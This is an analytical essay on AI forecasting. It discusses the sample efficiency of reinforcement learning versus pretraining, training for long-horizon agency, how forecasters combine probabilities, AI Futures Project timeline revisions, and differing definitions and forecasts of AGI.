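Cotra's formula counts examples, but some examples teach more than others. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared what models learn from text and from rewards in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Once pretraining is well under way, each token of text gives the model about 3 bits it couldn't have predicted. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result gives it at most one bit. On tasks that take a person an hour or two, it might write a million tokens first. Ord concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of computing by a factor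 of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

A pass-or-fail reward provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the average reward provides about 0.08 bits, because most successes are expected. Training for reliability, which long tasks depend on, therefore takes an especially large amount of computing. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Bits per sample* makes the related point that each sample in reinforcement learning takes more computing to produce and contains less information.

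Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he warns against relying on them too much. A lot of pretraining text is useless, whereas knowing whether you completed your task is nearly always useful. The bigger gap in the argument is that Ord estimates how much training each bit takes but not how many bits agency requires. Suppose pretraining has already given a model a thousand ways of working through a software project, one of which is good. Picking out the good one takes only ten bits in principle, since 2^10 is 1,024. Real training is much messier, because one reward at the end doesn't show which of the model's many choices led to it, but the number of bits needed could still be small.

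Ord thinks the loss will appear mainly in breadth. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, while reinforcement learning makes them very good at whatever the company chose to train. If he is right, agency may arrive one kind of work at a time. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimated that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computing on each answer. He concluded that the fast gains came from a very low starting point and would soon become impractical to continue. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data behind this estimate are limited and that the cost of any given ability falls fast.

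### Ten thousand years of tasks

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how much practice a broad agent's training could use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years to do them without a break. The model's reinforcement learning on these problems took about 6 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of what companies were then using for their largest pretraining runs. Using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would therefore take about 6,000 years of tasks. The three researchers didn't know how often future models would repeat each task, so they rounded this to 10,000 years, which is comparable to the human work that went into Windows Server 2008.

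Ten thousand years of practice would match a pretraining budget, but nobody has shown that it would be enough. The three also have an interest in the answer, since their company, Mechanize, builds training environments. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 2.2 million 40-hour tasks. Cotra's median was 22 trillion examples, ten million times as many. Even if a model tried each task several hundred times, Cotra's count would be more than 10,000 times larger.

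### Ways to need fewer long examples

Cotra had anticipated this gap. She calculated the average length of a training example when training mixes examples lasting from one second to a billion seconds, with each length ten times the last. If 80% of the examples have the shortest length, 80% of the remainder have the next, and so on, the average example lasts 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years. The training cost therefore varies by a factor of about 150,000, depending on how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

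Much of that transfer may come from text. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by an Epoch AI researcher, examined whether a task's length predicts the computing needed to learn it. The researcher concluded that developers can do most of the training on short tasks and add a little on long ones, so putting a task's full length into the formula overestimates the computing needed. Someone learning to run a company, for instance, probably gets much of the useful feedback in far less than a year. The researcher called the evidence weak, partly because published measurements of how data needs grow with model size disagree widely.

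According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of a set of tasks with a four-legged robot in August 2025, and people with AI help took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 did all but one in under ten minutes on its own. Clark attributes this to scaling up a general-purpose model, but outsiders can't tell how much related practice Opus 4.7 got in training.

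Experiments on practising the short pieces of a long task are less encouraging. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next. Their small model solved 83% of single problems but only 35% of two-problem chains, compared with the 69% expected if errors were independent. Further reinforcement learning on single problems raised the score on pairs to 39%. Training on single problems, then pairs, then threes, and so on up to five raised it to 59%. Training only on chains of five did not help, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn much from the rewards.

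He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry in exercises such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Practising single operations barely helped with sequences of operations, while practising sequences helped with both. *R-Horizon* (2025) likewise reports that training on combined problems instead of separate ones raised scores on pairs of competition problems by 17.4 points. So some of the skill needed for long tasks has to come from practice on tasks with several connected steps. These need not be very long, though, and Motwani and colleagues made theirs from existing short problems without collecting more data.

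The models may lack the ability to keep track of a growing record. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on examples of four-step jobs with data tables, without rewards. It then completed all 20 test jobs of four steps, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with sixteen. When the researchers' software showed it only the contents of the tables needed for the next step, it completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step jobs, though the software did part of the work by deciding what was relevant. A model about sixteen times larger completed 16 of 20 with everything visible and no special training, so the results from tiny models probably exaggerate how badly leading models would transfer to longer jobs.

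Another way to get more from each attempt is to grade it along the way. If a bug fix takes fifty steps and a grader marks each one, the model could get up to fifty bits of feedback instead of one. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used pairs of contrasting work records, with their own training signal, for 1,000 of its 8,000 training items. On all five benchmarks, the resulting models beat models trained only on final outcomes. *KLong* (2026) combines several of these methods. It trained an agent first on pieces of long work records, then through reinforcement learning with increasingly long time limits and automatically generated marking guides. The paper reports that the agent also improved at other coding tasks.

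Graders work best where quality is easy to define. Writing a grader for a conference organiser's decisions may be as hard as training the agent. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, reports that models still have poor judgement in many fields where reinforcement learning is difficult, and that their judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents.

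Synthetic environments avoid Ngo's calendar problem, because a simulated year can pass in hours. Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model practises rebuilding existing programs. MirrorCode later used this kind of task as a test. The original program provides free, precise grading, and the internet has plenty of software to copy. Training on such tasks at full length would still be expensive. Claude Opus 4.7's reconstruction of gotree cost $251, so a hundred attempts at that one program would cost about $25,000 at the same price.

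Redwood Research also doubts that companies can generally train on tasks as large as the ones customers assign, but thinks that skills may transfer from smaller tasks without much difficulty. It estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's task set, partly because such tasks suit reinforcement learning and partly because the model can keep testing and fixing its own work. One reader replied on LessWrong that the longest tasks go well mostly because they are easy to split into parts and delegate. If so, success on them is weaker evidence of agency than their length suggests. Barnett and colleagues don't expect replication training to produce good managers either.

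It is also unclear how well agents trained in one environment perform in another. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that most studies test agents on tasks similar to their training tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) states that researchers do not yet fully understand how to train agents for long tasks with many tools.

### Time horizons and the number of examples

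The growth of time horizons is not enough by itself to refute Cotra. Between early 2025 and late 2026, horizons rose about fortyfold, from an hour to a working week. Effective training computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows about tenfold a year, so it would have risen by a similar factor. This is roughly what we might see if the computation needed for training were exactly proportional to the length of the tasks.

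Training entirely on week-long examples would take far more computing than any company has used, yet models can do week-long software tasks. Cotra's rule for the number of training examples, 1,700 × P^0.8 for a model with P parameters, gives about 7 × 10^12 for GPT-4, which Ord takes to have roughly 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens of training text. Her count was therefore about right for pretraining, where an example is one token. But if each example lasted a 40-hour week, or 144,000 seconds, training would take more than 100,000 times as much computing as pretraining GPT-4 did.

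Cotra's multiplication therefore still holds, but the assumption that all the examples must be long is wrong, at least for software. Models seem to need trillions of short examples and far fewer long ones. Some of the speed may instead come from growth in effective computation, which Cotra also underestimated, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Better algorithms could explain a factor of ten or a hundred, but hardly 100,000.

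She expected training to need long examples because she thought a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and the evidence on that is mixed. By 2022 she had decided that AI might not need this ability to transform the economy, because models that automate AI research could do so without it. She hadn't seen much evidence that training the ability now took less computing. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games fits her estimate quite well, since the largest pretraining runs of 2025 already used about 30 times the computing she thought was needed to train a model that learns new games. But those games are small, and the models Epoch AI tested on a complex board game showed little sign of learning from one attempt to the next.

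## How forecasts of artificial general intelligence combine the two

A forecaster who thinks AGI requires both broad competence and agency has to combine two uncertain dates into one. If AI acquires the two abilities in parallel, AGI arrives on the later date. If agency builds on competence, AGI arrives on the date of competence plus a lag. Suppose the forecaster expects broad competence in 2029 and agency in 2033. Both methods then give 2033 for AGI. If competence instead arrives in 2027, the first method still gives 2033, but the second gives 2031.

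### Why the probabilities don't simply multiply

Most forecasts are probabilities, which are harder to combine than dates. Suppose someone gives broad competence an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and agency a 50% chance. The chance that both arrive by then is at most 50%, since both can't arrive unless agency does. It is at least 30%, because there is a 20% chance that competence doesn't arrive and a 50% chance that agency doesn't, so the chance that at least one doesn't arrive is at most 70%.

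Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance of both, which is correct only if the two are independent, so that the arrival of one would not change the odds of the other. This is unlikely, because the same companies build both with the same chips, and a war or a strict law would delay both. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, competence is certain to arrive by 2035 and agency has a 90% chance. If it is slow, the chances are 60% and 10%. These average out to the same 80% and 50%. Multiplying within each case gives a 90% chance of both if progress is fast and 6% if it is slow, which averages 48%. An answer near 30% would require progress on one to hold back the other, perhaps because companies could afford to train for only one of them.

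The error grows with the number of steps. If AGI had five requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, multiplying the chances would give 33%, but the true figure could be as high as 80% if they were all met together. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and got about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first stage is probably stronger than expected, so his estimated chance at the second should go up.

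Multiplying probabilities works if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of broad competence by 2035 and a 50% chance of agency by then. Multiplying the two is correct if the 50% applies only to futures where AI has broad competence by 2035. If the 50% is the overall chance of agency, it already accounts for futures without broad competence, and multiplying counts that risk twice.

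Combining medians causes a similar problem. If competence and agency each have a 50% chance of being developed by 2035, and the two are independent, the chance of having both by then is only 25%. The median date for AGI is therefore later than the median for either ability.

### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

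The first step, to which he gives 65%, is that it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring a lot of power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. They are also strategically aware, meaning that this model correctly represents the effects of gaining or losing power over people. The second step, which he puts at 80% if such systems are feasible, is that there are strong incentives to build them. The probability of both is therefore 52%.

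Carlsmith has three reasons for the 80%. The main one is that many of the jobs people want AI to do seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider situation. Training a general agent and then giving it particular jobs might also be the most efficient way to build a competent system. Finally, planning might emerge as an unintended by-product of making systems more sophisticated. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work, much as Drexler proposed. Carlsmith also distrusts his own intuitions about which tasks obviously need an agent.

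Later events support the first reason best, because companies have spent heavily on training agents. The evidence for the second is mixed, since pretraining has efficiently produced competence with little agency. We can't use Carlsmith's numbers to estimate separately when agency will arrive. His 65% estimate covers competence and agency together, and his 80% concerns whether companies will want such systems, not how long agency takes to develop.

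### A 36-year disagreement in 2023

In late 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked three forecasters in a written debate when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people could do entirely remotely that year. *AI Timelines*, the published debate, gives their median forecasts as 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil.

Kokotajlo and Cotra once disagreed about how much training on long examples agency would require. Cotra's 2020 estimate gave such training a lot of weight, while Kokotajlo expected mostly short examples and a few long ones. He suggested 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a moment is a second, the long tasks total at most 100 trillion seconds, so they would at most double the training compute. On Cotra's original assumption,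 making every example a million seconds long would multiply the compute by a million.

By 2023 Cotra accepted that short examples plus some tinkering was the most likely route, so disagreement about the route no longer explained the nine-year gap between their forecasts. She still thought models were poor at learning new things from the text in front of them and easily confused by strange or hostile inputs. Both weaknesses affect agency, but she thought developers could work around them with larger models and more engineering.

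She was also more worried than Kokotajlo about practical delays, because useful products had taken longer to appear than she had expected. She thought companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a training run within three or four years, and gave AI a 25% chance of being able to replace the remote workers by then. She expected progress to slow after that, because more computing power would require new chip factories and data centres. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably be able to replace the workers before spending ran into these limits.

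Most of the 27-year gap between Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts came from Erdil's doubt about the method. Cotra and Kokotajlo both estimated how much computing AGI would need and when companies would have it. Erdil said that if he fully accepted this kind of model, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and think it had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no clear route to AGI and expected it to take much longer, which is why he gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

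Erdil did include agency among the things that might go wrong. He thought the AI systems of the early 2030s might lose coherence over long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complicated programs or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. Nobody in the debate estimated how many years these weaknesses would add. The direct disagreement about training for long tasks probably explains only a few of the 36 years between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts, and the rest mostly comes from disagreements about practical delays, chip supply and how far to trust the model.

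All three agreed that their timelines would shorten if AI got much better at transferring what it learns. For example, a system trained on platform and adventure games might become decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards the others' views. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 come close, though the benchmark's puzzles are much simpler than a full game.

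AI has since advanced faster than in the future Erdil described as typical of his median. He imagined that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in 2025. He also imagined individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year after ten years. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026. Erdil has since cut his median to about 20 years. Kokotajlo's original median falls in late 2027, but in November 2026 the best model still failed more than half of the Remote Labor Index, so AI was a long way from replacing 99% of remote jobs.

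### Turning task lengths into dates

Kokotajlo later left OpenAI and started the AI Futures Project, a research group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI overtaking people at nearly everything during that year. Eli Lifland, one of its main contributors, explained Kokotajlo's original reasoning in a podcast interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at everything except long-horizon agency, and that scaling up training on long tasks by a few more factors of ten might be enough to add it. On this view, AGI arrives when AI gains long-horizon agency, and the date of broad competence hardly matters.

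The group's usual first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimated when it would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a length that seemed sufficient. For example, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. A one-year horizon, or about 2,000 working hours, is 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it 28 months later, in about July 2028.

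The table shows how other assumptions change the answer.

| Assumptions | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 hours to one working year, four months each | 7.0 | 28 | July 2028 |
| The same, but to three working years | 8.6 | 34 | January 2029 |
| To one working year at 80% success, starting from 3 hours in April 2026 | 9.4 | 38 | mid-2029 |
| From 16 hours to one working year, each doubling 10% faster than the last | 7.0 | 21 | December 2027 |

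Tripling the required task length adds only about six months, because it takes 1.6 more doublings. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds more, because models can reach 80% only on much shorter tasks. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his required task length from three years to one year, at 80% success, and moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group estimated that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

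The last row is the only one that brings the date forward, and Lifland thinks something like it is likely. He gives a 90% chance that the doublings will get faster for a given increase in computing and algorithmic efficiency. If AI eventually beats the best people at tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite, which can't happen on a curve with a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. He also thinks that going from 100-year projects to 500-year ones requires far fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones.

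His argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland told Filan that it is very hard to choose the shape of the curve, and that people disagree wildly about how capable an Automated Coder has to be. He also expects growth in spending and research staff to slow after a few years if AI hasn't automated much research by then, which would make each doubling take longer.

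The forecast date also depends on which tasks are used to measure time horizons. Redwood Research found a 20-fold gap between horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and horizons on METR's tasks, after expecting only a fourfold one. At four months per doubling, a 20-fold gap equals about 17 months of progress. Redwood Research also estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than METR's, which would delay the date by four to six months.

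### From an automated coder to AGI

By August the group had found what it considered a better measure, which was how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that this speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so his estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

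The calculation depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought people who expected AI to help had been less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic staff's estimates averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2029 if the speed-up is 1.2 and in about September 2027 if it is 4.

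The group's full forecasts in August combined both measures with AI company revenue. They assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

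The forecast date for AGI is likewise the date for an Automated Coder plus a lag. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, an appendix to *AI 2027*, uses a lag even when forecasting coding ability. One of its two methods estimates when AI will reach the top of a benchmark for AI research, then adds the time needed to get from there to real work at the best company.

The group expects that once AI can automate coding, it will automate the rest of AI research and then improve itself until it can do everything else. In this forecast, a high level of agency in software comes before expertise in many other kinds of work, which partly reverses the usual order. Drexler also expected automated research to speed up AI progress, but with many separate services doing the research.

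Lifland told Filan that the length of the lag is highly correlated with the time until the Automated Coder. If the Automated Coder arrives in a year, that suggests it needed relatively little computing and algorithmic progress, and the later steps probably will too. As in the example of fast and slow progress, a forecaster who estimates each step separately and multiplies the probabilities will underestimate the chance of an early AGI.

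### The November 2026 update

In a study of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7).

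Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply revised the group's forecasts. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a pace of 1.7 or more by November. The group now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, defined as the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

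The group's forecast varied with the method. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. The trend in the share of work that AI does at Anthropic gave late 2027, and the trend in the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. When the group kept only runs of its full model that matched METR's November estimate, the median was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May gave a later date.

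These methods are less independent than their agreement suggests, because most rely on recent data from one company about one kind of work. None of them tests whether AI can manage a long project in law or run a business. Even within Anthropic, staff using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, while METR measured a pace of progress about twice the earlier rate. These are different quantities, but the gap suggests that we shouldn't treat a productivity estimate as a measure of how much research AI has automated. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

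The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks forecasters should have learned much of this earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress.

The group's forecasts have moved by years in both directions. *AI 2027* made 2027 the most likely year. By the end of December 2025, the group was predicting superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single METR report. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but a forecast that can shift by three years after one report should have a wide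 range.

### What would count as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Its panel uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, which Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

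However, those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by then that AGI existed. Because the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 already assumes that AGI arrives, someone who held both expert views would multiply the two figures and get a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their overall median would therefore be later than 2050.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two widely quoted questions with much more specific criteria. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes a conversation test, resolves ambiguous pronouns, does well on a school mathematics exam, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The harder one is about a system that passes a two-hour conversation test, answers exam questions in many subjects, solves programming interview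 problems, and assembles a complicated model car from written instructions.

The game requires some agency, because the system has to explore and learn from its failures. Assembling the car takes many steps, but the steps are in the instructions, so it may need more dexterity than agency. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the harder definition covers robotics but leaves out long-horizon agency and original scientific insight. A system could therefore meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The robotics requirement could also push the date past the point when AI becomes very good at office work. Metaculus forecasters also tend to have an unusual interest in AI.

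| Forecast | Agency required | Volition required | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | Yes, because most jobs include long projects | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI, July 2026 | A little, to learn a game | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI, July 2026 | Very little | No | October 2032 |
| Automated Coder, Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Yes, in software | No | November 2027 to January 2030 |

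None of these four requires volition, because an AI that did any professional's work superbly on request, and nothing between requests, could satisfy them all. The Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't need volition either, because the company would give it the goal of building better AI.

Forecast dates differ partly because definitions of AGI differ, but people also disagree about how much is left to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His definition is less demanding than the panel's but still covers most long projects. He thinks AI is already "smart" enough in one sense, but still has problems including confusion, hallucination, a lack of agency and a poor understanding of its situation.

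Alexander then adds another lag, between AI that could do the work and AI that does half of it. He gives a 50% chance that this takes less than ten years. Adding ten years to his AGI median gives 2044, but the sum of two medians isn't generally the median of the total, especially when the two quantities depend on each other. For example, a more capable AI might arrive sooner and also help companies adopt it faster.

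Some forecasts can't be checked because they don't define AGI. Lee notes that Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition. The report grades its predictions each year, and it counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But at the end of 2027, people could reasonably grade its AGI prediction as either correct or wrong.

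### How past forecasts have done

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks it would have been reasonable to expect what the leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months.

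Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

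Forecasts of agency were closer. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still seemed plausible in October. Forecasts of economic effects were closer still. Todd and most other forecasters had expected little change in employment or economic output by late 2026, and there had been little.

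People underestimated progress most on short, difficult problems and less on longer tasks, and they were about right that the wider economy would hardly have changed. We would expect this pattern if AI's competence had advanced faster than its agency, and its agency faster than its use. But the sample is small, and a benchmark score isn't directly comparable with a time horizon. Todd also partly graded his own forecasts, although his largest errors all made him look too cautious.

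Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians hadn't yet fully checked it, and doing so could take years. Todd had given this kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

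The same researchers might still be right about AGI in the 2040s or 2050s, since solving a mathematics problem doesn't show that AI can do every office job. Todd thinks his earlier forecasts were too slow partly because he expected progress, which sped up in 2024, to slow back towards its earlier pace. Someone who made that mistake about benchmarks has probably made it about AGI too, but we can't tell from 18 months of results whether correcting it should make a median forecast of 2050 five years earlier or twenty.

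Even *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing and staff. They later raised the estimate to 75%, and by August the group put it at 70% to 90%. Anthropic's revenue in September was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by then. METR's November estimate also puts AI's effect on research speed about five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was thus much closer than the superforecasters were, although its forecasters had based it on their most likely year rather than their median.

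### Whether the date matters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the date AGI arrives doesn't matter very much. They don't think any level of AI ability will be as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion or change the world as suddenly. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because businesses have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments have to write new rules. Electricity and computers spread slowly for similar reasons. On this view, nobody would need to do anything differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

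They imagine a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that could search the web and use tools as it reasoned. It could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, and it might meet many definitions of AGI. But it would learn new skills only when its developers retrained it, and would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. Such a system is close to one with broad competence and limited agency. They are right that an employer would learn very little about which jobs it could do from hearing it called AGI.

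Their argument is weaker for AI research. In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo agreed that commercial products had arrived slowly, but argued that AI companies could use new abilities internally much sooner, because a tool for their own engineers doesn't have to suit ordinary customers. METR's findings at Anthropic support him, since AI sped up the company's research while AI's effects on national employment were still small. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, new abilities could appear faster than other businesses can adopt them, and slow adoption would do little to delay them.

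Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what a system can do from how much power people give it. Autonomy is a decision about deployment, so we can't infer from a date for AGI when people will stop approving each step. Knowing when a system could work unsupervised for weeks is still useful, because a company has to decide on the system's permissions before then. A date for agency in a particular kind of work is more useful for that decision than a date for AGI.
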